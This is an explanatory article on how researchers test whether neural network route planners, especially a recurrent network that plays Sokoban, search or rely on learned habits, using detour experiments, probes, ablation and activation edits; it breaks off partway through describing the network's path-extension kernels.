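# Search or learned heuristics in neural network planners when routes are disrupted

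## How a blocked route separates search from habit

Route finding means getting from one place to another through a set of connected places. Drivers do it on street maps, warehouse robots on floor plans, and puzzle players on boards of squares. Programmers have traditionally used a search algorithm, an explicit procedure that tries possible routes on a stored map and returns a good one. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to find routes without such a procedure in their code. A neural network turns an input, such as a picture of a maze, into an output, such as the next move, using many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs score well. Nobody specifies how the network should find routes, and the trained weights come with no explanation of how it does.

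A network trained to reach a goal may learn to carry out something like a search, or it may learn habits and rules of thumb that happen to work in the mazes it trained on. While the familiar routes stay open, the network's behavior looks much the same in either case, because both methods lead to the goal. Researchers therefore put a wall across the route, force the network onto a detour, or edit a signal inside the network, and compare the result with what a search algorithm would do. They have tried this on networks that play puzzle games, cross mazes and give directions for taxi rides.

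### Searching a graph

A graph represents a map as a set of points, called nodes, and lines, called edges, that join points one move apart. In a grid maze, every open square is a node, and an edge joins any two open squares that share a side. A route is a chain of edges. If every move is the same length, the shortest route is the one with the fewest edges.

Breadth-first search finds a shortest route by labelling squares with their distance from the start. It labels the start square 0, every square one move away 1, and the unlabelled neighbours of those squares 2, continuing until it labels the goal. The goal's label is the length of the shortest route, and stepping back from the goal through labels that decrease by one recovers the route. The method cannot miss a shortest route because it labels every square at distance *n* before any at distance *n* + 1. Its drawback is that it searches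 in all directions, including directly away from the goal.

A\* (pronounced "A star") cuts the cost with an estimate. For each square *n* on the edge of the explored region it computes

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*),

where *g*(*n*) is the number of moves from the start to *n* and *h*(*n*) is a guess at the number still to come. It then expands the square with the smallest *f*, which means that it generates that square's neighbours and scores them in turn. On a grid, *h* is usually the number of rows plus the number of columns between the square and the goal, ignoring walls. Walls can only make a route longer, so this guess never overshoots, and under that condition A\* is certain to return a shortest route.

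Bidirectional search grows one wave from the start and another from the goal and stops when they meet. If every position offers three new continuations and the goal is ten moves away, a single wave generates about 3¹⁰, or 59,049, positions at its outer edge, while two waves of five moves together generate 2 × 3⁵, or 486. On an open grid, where many routes lead to the same squares, bidirectional search reduces the number of positions by only about half.

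These algorithms differ, but they have the same basic parts. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) lists four that any search algorithm needs: a representation of states, which on a grid are positions; a transition model, which gives the state that each move leads to; a heuristic function for choosing which state to expand next; and a value function for choosing a plan once the search is over. In A\*, the heuristic function is *f*, and the value of a finished plan is its actual length. Researchers can look for these four parts inside a network, where nobody has labelled them.

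### Plans without search

Having a plan does not require having searched for one. A driver who copies a list of turns from a friend has a plan but has not compared any routes. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as a process that generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. For a network, the interesting plans are those it represents internally before it makes the moves.

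In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent (any system that chooses actions) as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. A network that drafts one route, detects that it leads into a wall and redrafts it would meet this definition, whereas the 2024 definition of search requires a selection among competing plans. Bush and colleagues studied the same type of network as Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), one that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Bush and colleagues saw a strong resemblance to bidirectional search in it, while Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it does not generate several plans and pick the best. The two groups disagree partly about how the network works and partly about terminology.

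Two simpler processes can look like search. A *habit* repeats a route or move that worked in training, whether or not it still leads to the goal. A *learned heuristic* is a rule of thumb that picks a move without comparing whole routes, such as taking whichever open move leads nearer the goal. (The heuristic function in A\* is different because it guides a comparison of routes instead of replacing it.) A learned heuristic is harder to rule out than a habit because it responds to the present surroundings and so can cope with changes that defeat a habit.

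### One wall on a small grid

In a grid of three rows and five columns, the start is at the left end of the middle row and the goal is at the right end. With every square open, the shortest route is four moves to the right. A wall on the middle square blocks that route.

An agent that replays the memorised route makes one good move and then walks into the wall. An agent that always reduces its distance to the goal makes the same move, then stalls beside the wall, three squares from the goal, because every open move would increase that distance to four. Breadth-first search finds a six-move route around the wall: one move to leave the middle row, four across and one back. Eight different routes have this length, four above the wall and four below. Breadth-first search labels all thirteen other open squares before it reaches the goal, whereas A\* expands only six if it breaks ties in favour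 of the square nearer the goal.

Success after a single blockage does not prove search, because a slightly better rule of thumb can also get the agent around the wall. Under this rule, the agent takes any open move that brings it nearer the goal, but never undoes its last move. If no such move exists, it steps up, or failing that down, or failing that wherever it can. At the wall, this agent steps up, moves right twice, and comes down to the goal with its last two moves. It arrives in six moves, the same number as breadth-first search, using only the neighbouring squares and the direction of the goal.

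A dead end is a harder test. With a second wall on the upper square of the middle column, the top left corner leads nowhere. The sidestepping agent reaches the first wall, steps up into the corner, and finds the way right blocked. It may not step back down, so it goes left, down, and right, which returns it to where it was four moves earlier, facing the same way. It repeats this loop forever. Breadth-first search again finds a six-move route, this time along the bottom row.

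| Procedure | No wall | Wall on the middle square | Walls on the middle and upper squares of the middle column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised route | 4 moves | hits the wall on move 2 | hits the wall on move 2 |
| Always reduce the distance | 4 moves | stalls after move 1 | stalls after move 1 |
| Sidestep, upwards first | 4 moves | 6 moves | circles without end |
| Breadth-first search | 4 moves | 6 moves | 6 moves |

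Even the pocket does not settle whether an agent searches. An agent that prefers to sidestep downwards would get through this one in six moves, so a tester needs pockets on both sides and in many mazes. Even then, an agent could succeed without comparing two routes by following the wall on one side, which works in any maze of corridors whose walls all join up. The agent's path is better evidence than whether it arrives. A wall-follower walks into the pocket and out again, whereas an agent that searches a map showing the walls never enters it. The tester also has to know what the agent could see, because a searching agent that can discover walls only by bumping into them may enter the pocket at least once.

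### What rats did at the barrier

Psychologists studied blocked routes long before neural networks were trained. In the first half of the twentieth century, stimulus-response theorists held that a rat in a maze learns connections between what it senses and what it does, which amount to pure habit. The American psychologist Edward Tolman thought that rats learn something closer to a map. Blocking a path seemed like the way to settle the question because of what an animal must do to get around it. According to Spiers and Gilbert (2015), in *Solving the detour problem in navigation*, the animal must detect the change, inhibit the action it was about to take, and select another, which may mean first moving away from the goal.

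The best-known experiment appears in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut* (Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish, 1946). Tolman and his colleagues trained rats to cross a round table, run through an alley and follow a roundabout path to food. They then closed the alley and added twelve long paths that fanned out from the table, ten degrees apart. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 (36 percent) took the path that pointed almost exactly at the old feeding place. Only 9 percent took either of the two paths closest to the one they had practised. A lamp stood behind the food, so the rats may have just run to the light. Tolman and his colleagues replied that the light looked much the same from the paths on either side of the popular one, and only five rats took those two paths.

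The reply is weaker now because the effect is hard to reproduce. The meta-analysis *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026) covers 47 experiments of this kind from 13 studies. Subjects chose the shortcut more often than chance in 17 percent of the experiments, and an unremarkable path more often than chance in 13 percent. In 32 percent they favoured a path right next to the training path, which is about what a slightly imprecise habit would produce. A rat that runs straight towards remembered food also needs a sense of direction and distance, which Spiers and Gilbert call a goal vector, but it need not have compared routes. The fan of paths could therefore at best have shown that rats do not act purely from habit.

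An earlier maze, built by Tolman and Honzik in 1930, bears more directly on search. Three alleys of increasing length led to the food, and the two shorter ones shared their last stretch. Rats learned to take the second alley when a block closed the first. Tolman and Honzik then moved the block to the shared stretch. A rat following a learned order of preference should now try the second alley, while one that knows the layout should go straight to the third. They reported that the rats tended to choose the third.

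Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model*, got the same result from 40 simulated rats. Each place in the maze has its own group of model neurons. A signal starts at the goal and spreads from group to group, weakening at every relay, and the simulated rat heads wherever the signal is strongest. A block in the maze also blocks the signal, so the signal that reaches the rat has come by the shortest open route. This is breadth-first search run backwards from the goal. The network does it without producing a list of routes, so anyone looking for search inside a neural network has to allow for forms that don't use one.

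### Three kinds of stored knowledge

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, has since made the old dispute precise. The theories differ in what information the agent stores, and a closed route makes each kind of information outdated in a different way.

The simplest agent stores one number per place, the *cached value* *V*(*s*), which estimates the reward to come from place *s*. After each move from *s* to *s*′ with reward *R* it nudges the number:

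*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α[*R* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)].

Here α sets the speed of learning, and γ, a number below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. On the small grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and γ = 0.9, the start square has a learned value of 0.9³, or about 0.73. Once the middle square closes, the best remaining route is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The stored value stays at 0.73 until the agent has set out again and updates from new experience have reached the start square. The modern account explains habit as reliance on stored values like this one, which change only through new experience.

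An agent with a *successor representation* calculates the value of a place from two stored quantities. *M*(*s*, *s*′) is the discounted number of visits to *s*′ that the agent can expect after leaving *s*, and *w*(*s*′) is the reward weight of *s*′. The value is *V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *s*′)*w*(*s*′). If the food moves, the agent corrects every value at once by changing *w*. If a passage closes, *M* becomes wrong. *M* summarises whole journeys, but learning about the barrier corrects only the entries for the place beside it.

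A *model-based* agent stores where each move leads and what reward it brings, and calculates values from this each time it has to choose. Once the agent records that a new wall blocks one move, its next calculation updates every value that depends on that move.

Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated a Tolman-style detour to distinguish search from habit. Each agent first learned the short route to a reward. The researchers then placed it repeatedly next to a new barrier, so that it learned about the barrier only there, and returned it to the start. The agent with the successor representation headed for the barrier, while the model-based agent took the detour on its first try. No learning rate or other setting fixed the agents that failed, because the problem was what they stored.

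*Model-free training* means that a network learns from rewards without a simulator or an explicit model to plan with. The term often causes confusion because it describes only the training and leaves open what the finished network contains. A large enough network could learn its own transition model during training, which is why these networks are interesting.

Search and habit become harder to tell apart over repeated trials. In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) gave 9 rats, 18 people and a set of simulated agents the same sequence of 25 maze layouts, with ten trials on each. Agents with cached values lingered near the barriers and often failed. Model-based agents reached the goal most often. Agents with a successor representation began with much the same errors as the cached-value agents but learned to avoid the dead ends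 within a few trials, and their values best explained behaviour in 70 percent of the human trials and 60 percent of the rat trials. Intermediate mechanisms such as the successor representation are therefore plausible, and the first attempt after a change is better evidence of the mechanism than the tenth.

A poor first attempt does not rule out planning either, because a planner can only use the information it has. In a simulation from *Flexible navigation with neuromodulated cognitive maps* (2026), an agent that navigates by an internal map met a new wall in the middle of a trial. Its collisions rose sharply at once because the map was out of date, and in 9 of 64 runs it failed to get back to the goal within the time limit. A fair test measures what the agent does after it has had the chance to register the wall.

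### What planning is worth when barriers move

*When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of planning over rules of thumb, using hand-written agents on 15-by-15 grids with barriers on 30 percent of the squares. Each simulated day, the agent travelled from home to food, seeing only the squares next to it. About a tenth of the barriers moved overnight. Two percent of the agent's moves also went astray, which disrupted its *localisation*, its running estimate of where it was.

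One agent remembered the last action it took at each place and repeated it the next day. Another kept dated memories of what it had seen, estimated how reliable each memory was from its age, built a likely map and ran A\* on it, replanning whenever an unexpected barrier stopped it. Both explored the least-visited squares when they had no better option. Over 50 environments and 20 days, the agent that repeated its past actions averaged 209 steps to the food, while the planner averaged 80. An agent with perfect knowledge needed 15.5.

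Moving barriers account for only part of the gap. With no barrier changes and no stray moves, the agent that followed remembered paths averaged 39 steps per trip and the planner averaged 18, because a remembered path includes the detours the agent made when it first found the route. Disruption mainly widens this gap, from 21 wasted steps per trip to 129, and some of that increase comes from the stray moves.

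Averages can be a misleading way to judge rules of thumb. An agent that followed a smell-like sense of which moves led towards the food, and explored the least-visited squares when it got stuck, averaged 99 steps, not far behind the planner. Without that exploration, the same greedy rule soon gets stuck in a dead end. The planner's lead over a greedy agent with random exploration grew to more than thirtyfold on larger and more cluttered grids with no stray moves. As stray moves became more common, the lead shrank and the greedy agent could eventually do better, because a planned route helps little when the agent is wrong about its position.

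Madani and colleagues also tried a neural network with model-free training. On an empty grid, it took about 200 days to bring its average down to 20 steps. With barriers on a tenth of the squares, its learning became unstable, and some days took tens of thousands of steps. This network had to learn each world from scratch, whereas the Sokoban players trained on 900,000 levels before testing. Its difficulties are therefore weak evidence about what the Sokoban players can do.

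### Reading and editing a network

Researchers can rarely rule out a sophisticated heuristic from a network's behaviour alone, so they also examine its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict one fact from a network's activations, such as whether the agent will later move up from a given square. A linear probe, the usual kind, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results to get a score for each possible answer, and picks the highest. Accurate prediction suggests that the activations contain the information in an accessible form, but the probe may instead be computing the answer from a copy of the maze. To test for this, Bush and colleagues trained comparison probes on the raw observation and found that these did much worse. The network may also carry the information without using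 it. Taufeeque and colleagues report in their 2025 paper that earlier Sokoban probes had relied partly on activations that merely varied along with the plan. Even a perfect probe for the next twenty moves doesn't show where those moves came from, since a probe can predict a memorised route as well as one found by search.

*Ablation* removes or neutralises one part of the network. A collapse in performance suggests that the network needed that part, but it might have needed it only for detecting walls, or the damage might have pushed the remaining activations into a range that never occurred in training. In the 2025 Sokoban study, the experimenters guarded against this by setting the stored values of the ablated parts to zero and recomputing them from the previous observation only. This erased what those parts had carried over from earlier moves but kept their short-term information. They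 also compared groups of equal size, since removing more of a network does more harm. An ablation with no effect is ambiguous too, because another part may take over the removed part's function.

*Steering* pushes the network in a chosen direction, either by adding a signal to its activations or by rescaling its weights. Suppose a probe with weights *p* reads "up" from activations *h* with a score of *h*·*p*. The smallest edit that raises the score to a target α is

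*h*′ = *h* + (*p*/‖*p*‖²) · max(0, α − *h*·*p*),

which is the edit that Taufeeque and colleagues used in 2024. Too low a target changes nothing, and too high a target makes the agent act at random. If the agent then moves up, the signal helps to cause the move. The same paper calls a plan *causally represented* only when it passes both tests: a simple probe can read the future moves, and editing the activations changes the moves to match.

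A network can represent a plan that causally affects its moves without having found that plan by search. A stored habit would pass both tests if the network kept its upcoming moves in its activations. To make a case for search, an experimenter has to find more than one candidate route inside the network, find a signal that reflects where each route would lead, and show that changing this signal for one route makes the network choose another.

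## How a Sokoban network stores its intended route

Sokoban is a puzzle game about moving boxes around a warehouse. The player steps up, down, left or right on a grid of walls and open floor, and wins by getting every box onto a marked target square. The player can push boxes but not pull them. Stepping into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, but if a wall or another box is in the way, nothing moves.

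Because of this last rule, some mistakes are permanent. A box pushed into a corner stays there, because the player would have to stand inside the wall to push it out. Other mistakes take longer to show. For example, a dead-end corridor might have a target in its mouth and a box right beside that target, with a second box and a second target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target fills that target but seals the corridor, so the player can never reach the far box. The player has to move the near box out of the way first. Whether the first push is right depends on what the player will need to do many moves later, so a player who always fills the next available target loses the level.

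This need for foresight makes Sokoban a popular test of planning. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) released about 1.5 million levels that later studies also use. Each level has four boxes and four targets on a 10-by-10 grid, with an outer ring of wall that leaves an 8-by-8 playing area. The "unfiltered" levels come straight from a level generator. The "medium" levels are ones that a small trained network failed to solve in ten attempts, and the "hard" levels are ones that a larger network failed to solve in ten attempts.

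### A memory in the shape of the board

Guez and colleagues built the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) from standard parts to find out whether a network could learn to plan without components designed for planning. An encoder first turns the picture of the board into 32 grids, called *channels*, each with one number per square.

The information then passes through three layers. Each layer computes new values for a square from the 3-by-3 patch around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board, an operation known as convolution. Each layer also has a memory, of a type called long short-term memory (LSTM). For every square and channel, the layer updates a stored value *c*, the cell state, and passes on a value *h*, the hidden state:

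*c*′ = *f*·*c* + *i*·*u*,  *h* = *o*·tanh(*c*′).

Here *u* is new information, and tanh squeezes any number to between −1 and 1. The *gates* *f*, *i* and *o* are numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer recomputes each time. They set how much of the old value stays, how much new information enters, and how much of the result the rest of the network receives.

The three layers run in order, and the whole stack runs three times before each move, so the board goes through nine layers of processing. Each run of the stack is called a *tick*. A convolution carries information only one square at a time, so Guez and colleagues added a shortcut that gives each layer the average and maximum of every channel across the whole board. After the third tick, a small ordinary network takes the top layer's output and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward. The memory carries over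 to the next move.

The three layers have 96 channels in total, each with the same shape as the board. The channels could therefore store a route as directions marked on the squares it crosses.

The network learned only from rewards. It gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box pushed onto a target, and it lost 1 for each box pushed off a target and a small amount for every step. The training was model-free in a strict sense, because the DRC has neither a simulator nor an architecture that copies a planning algorithm. The project page *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a companion to the probe study by Bush and colleagues, counts both as explicit world models.

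After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99 percent of unfiltered levels it had not been trained on. In the same tests, a network with an explicit learned model of the game solved 84 percent, and a similar recurrent network without the board-shaped memory solved 74 percent.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They argued that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from little data and make good use of extra time, and they found that the DRC did all three. After training on only 10,000 levels, it did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on familiar ones, compared with 33.5 points for a smaller version with one layer and one tick. After training on levels with four boxes, it lost only 3.5 points on levels with seven. The network therefore cannot be replaying memorised complete routes, since it has none for a new level, but these tests don't show what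 it computes instead.

### Two questions about every square

To look inside, Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC, with the same three layers and three ticks. It received the 8-by-8 board as symbols instead of a picture and solved 97.3 percent of unfiltered test levels. A move in Sokoban affects only the squares around the player, so the researchers expected a plan to consist of facts about single squares. They chose two:

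- *Agent approach direction*: will the agent step onto this square again, and if so, from which direction will it come next time?
- *Box push direction*: will the agent push a box off this square again, and if so, in which direction will the next one go?

Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The correct answer depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill it in only after the game ended. The answer for a square can also change during play, and it becomes "never" once the agent has crossed that square for the last time.

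The researchers trained linear probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. The smaller probe reads the 32 cell-state values that one layer holds for one square. With only 160 weights, it has little capacity to work out a route by itself. The larger probe reads the 3-by-3 patch around the square. Control probes of both sizes read the board instead of the network's activations.

On most squares the answer is "never", and a probe that always gave this answer would be right most of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score. For each answer, F1 combines the share of the probe's predictions that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds, and a perfect probe scores 1. Averaging their scores over the five answers gives:

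| What the probe reads | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| Board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Board, 3-by-3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1, one square | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Layer 2, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Layer 3, one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Best layer, 3-by-3 patch | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Probes that read the network's activations at a square predict what will happen there far better than control probes that read the board. Reading nine squares instead of one doubles the controls' score but adds little to the activation probes' score, so the network stores most of its information about a square at that square.

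The controls are not strong baselines, however. One square of the board shows only what is on it, whereas the network's activations for that square also carry information gathered from other squares through many convolutions. The gap is therefore little evidence of how much computation the network did to produce the answers.

The network seems to organise its plan by place rather than by time. Bush and colleagues tested whether it stores a list of future moves, such as left, left, up, right, using probes that read a whole layer and predict the agent's action one to ten moves ahead. These probes have 64 times as many weights as the one-square probes, but they did only slightly better than their control.

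When the researchers drew the decoded answers as arrows on the board, the arrows tended to form paths from particular boxes to particular targets. Many of these plans contained mistakes, more often in the agent's path than in the box routes, and the network almost always corrected them later in the game. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network mainly plans the box routes and then adds the walking needed to carry them out.

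### Fifty moves ahead

Taufeeque and colleagues measured how far ahead the plan extends. For their 2024 study, they trained a separate DRC that took the board as input in the form of a 10-by-10 picture, and they probed it on hard levels, where greedy play fails. Their probe for box movements, which read all three layers at a square, predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The median solution of an unfiltered training level takes 30 steps, so the stored plan can be longer than the whole solution of an ordinary level.

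These tests skip the first five steps of each game, when the plan is still forming. The F1 score, which also penalises arrows for moves that never happen, was 0.86 for the boxes and 0.72 for the agent's own path.

The researchers then edited the activations to change the probe's output to a different direction. For boxes, the move changed to match 49.3 percent of the time. Many of the failed edits would have put a box where it could no longer reach a target, so the researchers also tried all three alternative directions at each point and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously ruining the level. By this more generous measure, the box edits succeeded 82.5 percent of the time. Edits to the agent's own path succeeded 7.1 percent of the time on the first measure and 20.7 percent on the second.

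When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing, the network usually replaced the inferior plan they had imposed with a better one. This suggests that it keeps recomputing the plan as it plays. But the researchers also point out that they had edited only one square at a time, so the rest of the original plan was still in the network and could have overridden the change.

### From probes to single channels

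A probe mixes many activations, so it is hard to say exactly where the plan is. In the path channels paper (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026), Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 hidden-state channels of the network from their 2024 study without using probes. They found that many channels were already maps of future moves. In one channel, for instance, a square has a high activation if the agent is going to push a box down from it.

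Of the network's 96 channels, 59 are classified as *path channels*. Twenty of these track box movements, ten track the agent's movements, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight hold only the agent's next action, eight mark objects, mainly targets, and 21 have no clear meaning.

These labels are approximate. To check them, the researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from the objects on the board and the future moves of the agent and the boxes. The correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.66 for the box-movement channels and 0.51 for the agent-movement channels. Without the future moves, the correlations fell below 0.20. The channels clearly contain information about future moves, but also a good deal that the labels miss.

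Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves about 10 to 50 steps away. This division lets the network store a plan by place even when two boxes need to cross the same square in different directions. Suppose one box will move right from a square and another will later move down from it. At that square, the short-term "right" channel is active and suppresses the short-term "down" channel, while a long-term "down" channel stores the later move. Once the first box has gone through, the suppression ends and the later move transfers to the short-term "down" channel.

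The network also has to remove moves from the stored route once the agent has made them. When the agent arrives on a new square, the encoder cancels the stored move by sending the path channels a signal with the opposite sign. Four other channels determine the next action by picking out the move stored at the agent's current square. Four more spread this move over the whole board, where the output network reads it.

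Taufeeque and colleagues used ablation to test whether the network depends on the path channels, erasing only the information that channels had carried over from earlier moves. On medium levels, erasing this information from the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6 percent, while erasing it from the other 37 channels lowered the rate by 10.5 percent. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased it from a random 37 of the path channels. This lowered the solve rate by 41.3 percent, about four times the drop for the 37 non-path channels.

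The network still solved some levels after losing all its path memory, perhaps because it could plan those levels again from scratch at each move. The drop of 10.5 percent also shows that the other channels matter somewhat. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, these channels mostly hold short-term information, including some for rules of thumb about the next move.

The researchers also edited the channels directly, at 10,000 points in play, to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. The scores for the 2024 probes are the more generous ones:

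| What the researchers edited | Share of edits that worked |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels that cover the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box movements, through the probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent movements, through the probe | 20.7% |

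The scores near 100 percent are the least informative about planning, because those channels feed the output almost directly, so changing them is close to changing the move itself. For boxes, the path channels do slightly better than the probe, but the margins of error overlap. The gap is much larger for the agent's own path, where the path channels score 53.2 percent and the probe scores 20.7 percent. The 53.2 percent probably understates the influence of these channels, because they affect the agent's next move only when it is not pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was.

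Taufeeque and colleagues also found both short-term and long-term path channels in four more DRCs that they trained from different random starting points. An automatic labelling method identified 28 to 36 planning channels in each of the four and 38 in the original. This method is stricter and less complete than inspection by eye, so its counts are not comparable with the figure of 59.

### Forcing the longer route

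Most of these edits aimed to change a single move, but a stored plan should also determine the agent's route through a whole level. Bush and colleagues tested this by trying to make their network take a long route when a short one was available.

They designed 25 levels of each of two types, then rotated and mirrored them to get 200 of each. In *Agent-Shortcut* levels, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by a short path or a long one. In *Box-Shortcut* levels, three boxes start next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by a short route or a long one. Without interference, the network takes the short option.

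The intervention adds a probe's weights for a chosen answer to the cell state of one layer at a given square:

*g*′ = *g* + *w*,

where *g* stands for the 32 activations at the square and *w* for the probe's 32 weights for that answer. On the squares of the short route, the researchers added the weights for "never", and they repeated this at every step. They also added a direction at one further square. In Agent-Shortcut levels, this was the first square of the long path, and in Box-Shortcut levels it was the square where the fourth box started. They stopped adding the direction once the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. The rest of the long route received no edits. A trial counted as a success only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route.

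Any large disturbance might divert the agent, so the researchers repeated the experiment with the weights of untrained, random probes, scaled to about the same size. The table gives the average over five probes of each kind, with the standard deviation:

| Level type | Layer edited | Trained probes | Random probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut | 1 | 94.6% ± 0.5 | 33.7% ± 32.7 |
| Agent-Shortcut | 2 | 90.1% ± 1.9 | 29.8% ± 36.8 |
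| Agent-Shortcut | 3 | 98.8% ± 0.0 | 27.8% ± 37.9 |
| Box-Shortcut | 1 | 56.2% ± 1.4 | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
| Box-Shortcut | 2 | 72.7% ± 1.1 | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
| Box-Shortcut | 3 | 80.6% ± 2.4 | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

The trained probes beat the random ones at every layer, but the random ones did surprisingly well. In Agent-Shortcut levels, some random edits made the agent take the long route in many levels, while others hardly ever did. These levels have only two routes, so disrupting the short one may sometimes be enough to send the agent down the other. The most convincing result is therefore for box routes in layer 3, where the trained probes succeeded in 80.6 percent of trials and the random ones in 4.1 percent. The effect on box routes in layer 1 is much weaker.

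Bush and colleagues also examined the plan after the edit. In the examples they illustrated, they had supplied only the first arrow of the long route, and the arrows decoded after four steps showed that the network had filled in the rest.

The interventions were less successful without the "never" edits, and the drop was much larger for the agent's path than for the box routes. Bush and colleagues think this suggests that the network plans the two differently, with the agent's path depending more on which squares to avoid.

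An experiment with the sealed-corridor trap makes it less plausible that an arrow just triggers a move and the agent then continues along the only path left unspoiled. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which a box stands beside a target in the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Unless the network gets extra computation before its first move, it fails all of them because it pushes the near box onto the near target. The researchers added a single arrow on that target, representing the agent's own path into the corridor. With this arrow in layer 2, the network solved most of the levels, which required pushing the near box out of the way.

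The arrow concerned only where the agent would walk, yet it changed where the agent pushed the box, so something in the network must have linked the two. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network checks whether planned moves conflict, either in layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3. As evidence, they found that an arrow for the box itself did no better than random edits in layer 2 but worked well in layer 3.

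The DRC thus stores a route in advance and acts on it, but it could still have assembled that route from memorised pieces. The same local patterns recur across the 900,000 training levels, such as a box against a wall, a bend in a corridor or a target in an alcove. Although the network cannot have memorised the solutions to new levels, it could have learned which arrow usually belongs in each pattern and covered the board with arrows without working out where the pushes lead. Even the long route that grew from one arrow could be the network completing a familiar pattern. To find out whether the DRC does more than this, researchers had to trace how its weights place each arrow.

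## How the route is built from both ends

Bush and colleagues decoded their network's arrows tick by tick during the first few steps of a level. A short run of arrows formed at a box or a target and then grew across the board. In one level, a run grew backwards from a target during the first five ticks until it reached a box. In another, a run growing forwards from a box joined one growing backwards from a target. Elsewhere, the routes for two targets grew during the same tick.

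Bush and colleagues give five examples each of forward, backward and parallel growth. They designed the levels by hand to make the arrows easy to follow, and they picked the examples to illustrate each pattern. The examples show that the network can build routes in this way, but not how often it does or what makes the next arrow appear. In *Interpreting learned search* (2025), an earlier version of the path channels paper, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced the growth to particular weights in the network from their 2024 study.

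### The update at one square

The network makes little use of the cell state that its layers carry from one tick to the next. When the researchers replaced the cell state at the first tick of every step with its average value, performance fell by 21 percent. Doing the same to *f*, the gate on the old cell state, cost less than 3 percent. Replacing the hidden state, the new information or either of the other gates left the network unable to solve any level. The researchers therefore simplified the update to

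*h* ≈ *o* · tanh(μ + *i*·*u*).

Here μ is a constant that replaces the old cell state. As in the full update, *u* is the new information, *i* is the gate that admits it, and *o* is the gate on the output *h*. In this network, *o* ranges from −1 to 1, so unlike a standard output gate, it can reverse the sign of the result.

The new information comes from three sources:

*u* = tanh(*K*₁ ∗ *e* + *K*₂ ∗ *h*<sub>below</sub> + *K*₃ ∗ *h*<sub>own</sub> + *b*).

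Here, *e* is the encoder's representation of the board, and *h*<sub>below</sub> is the hidden state that the layer below has just produced. For the bottom layer, *h*<sub>below</sub> is the top layer's output from the previous tick. The layer's own hidden state from the previous tick is *h*<sub>own</sub>, and *b* is a constant. Each *K* is a *kernel*, a small grid of learned weights that a convolution (∗) applies around every square. The gates *i* and *o* use the same three inputs with their own kernels.

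A loss of 21 percent is too large to ignore, so the simplified formula describes the network's behavior on most levels but not all. It still shows how a route lasts from one tick to the next. Little of the route passes through the cell state, so the network must rewrite it at every tick from its previous output. The kernels that rewrite the route also extend it.

### Starting, lengthening, turning and stopping

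The encoder starts the routes. It consists of two convolutions with no nonlinearity between them, so the researchers could merge it with a layer's kernel into a single 9-by-9 kernel that maps the coloured picture to a path channel. For a channel that marks rightward pushes, the merged kernel responds on squares that have a box a few squares to their left or a target a few squares to their right. This produces one short run of "right" marks leading away from the box and another leading up to the target. The agent's square starts runs in the same way a box does.

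*Linear extension kernels* then lengthen each run. In a "right" channel, some weights copy activation one square to the right, which extends a route forwards from a box. Others copy it one square to the left, which extends a route backwards from a target.

*Turn kernels* pass activation from one direction's channel to another's. A box that moves down into a square might move right next, so a "down" mark adds some activation to the "right" channel on the square below. The same kernel also works backwards. A box about to move down from a square might have been pushed there from the left, so the "down" mark also adds activation to the "right" channel on the square to its left.

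Ignoring the gates, the signal that reaches a square in the "right" channel is roughly

*a*(*R*<sub>left</sub> + *R*<sub>right</sub>) + *b*(*D*<sub>above</sub> + *D*<sub>right</sub>) − *s*,

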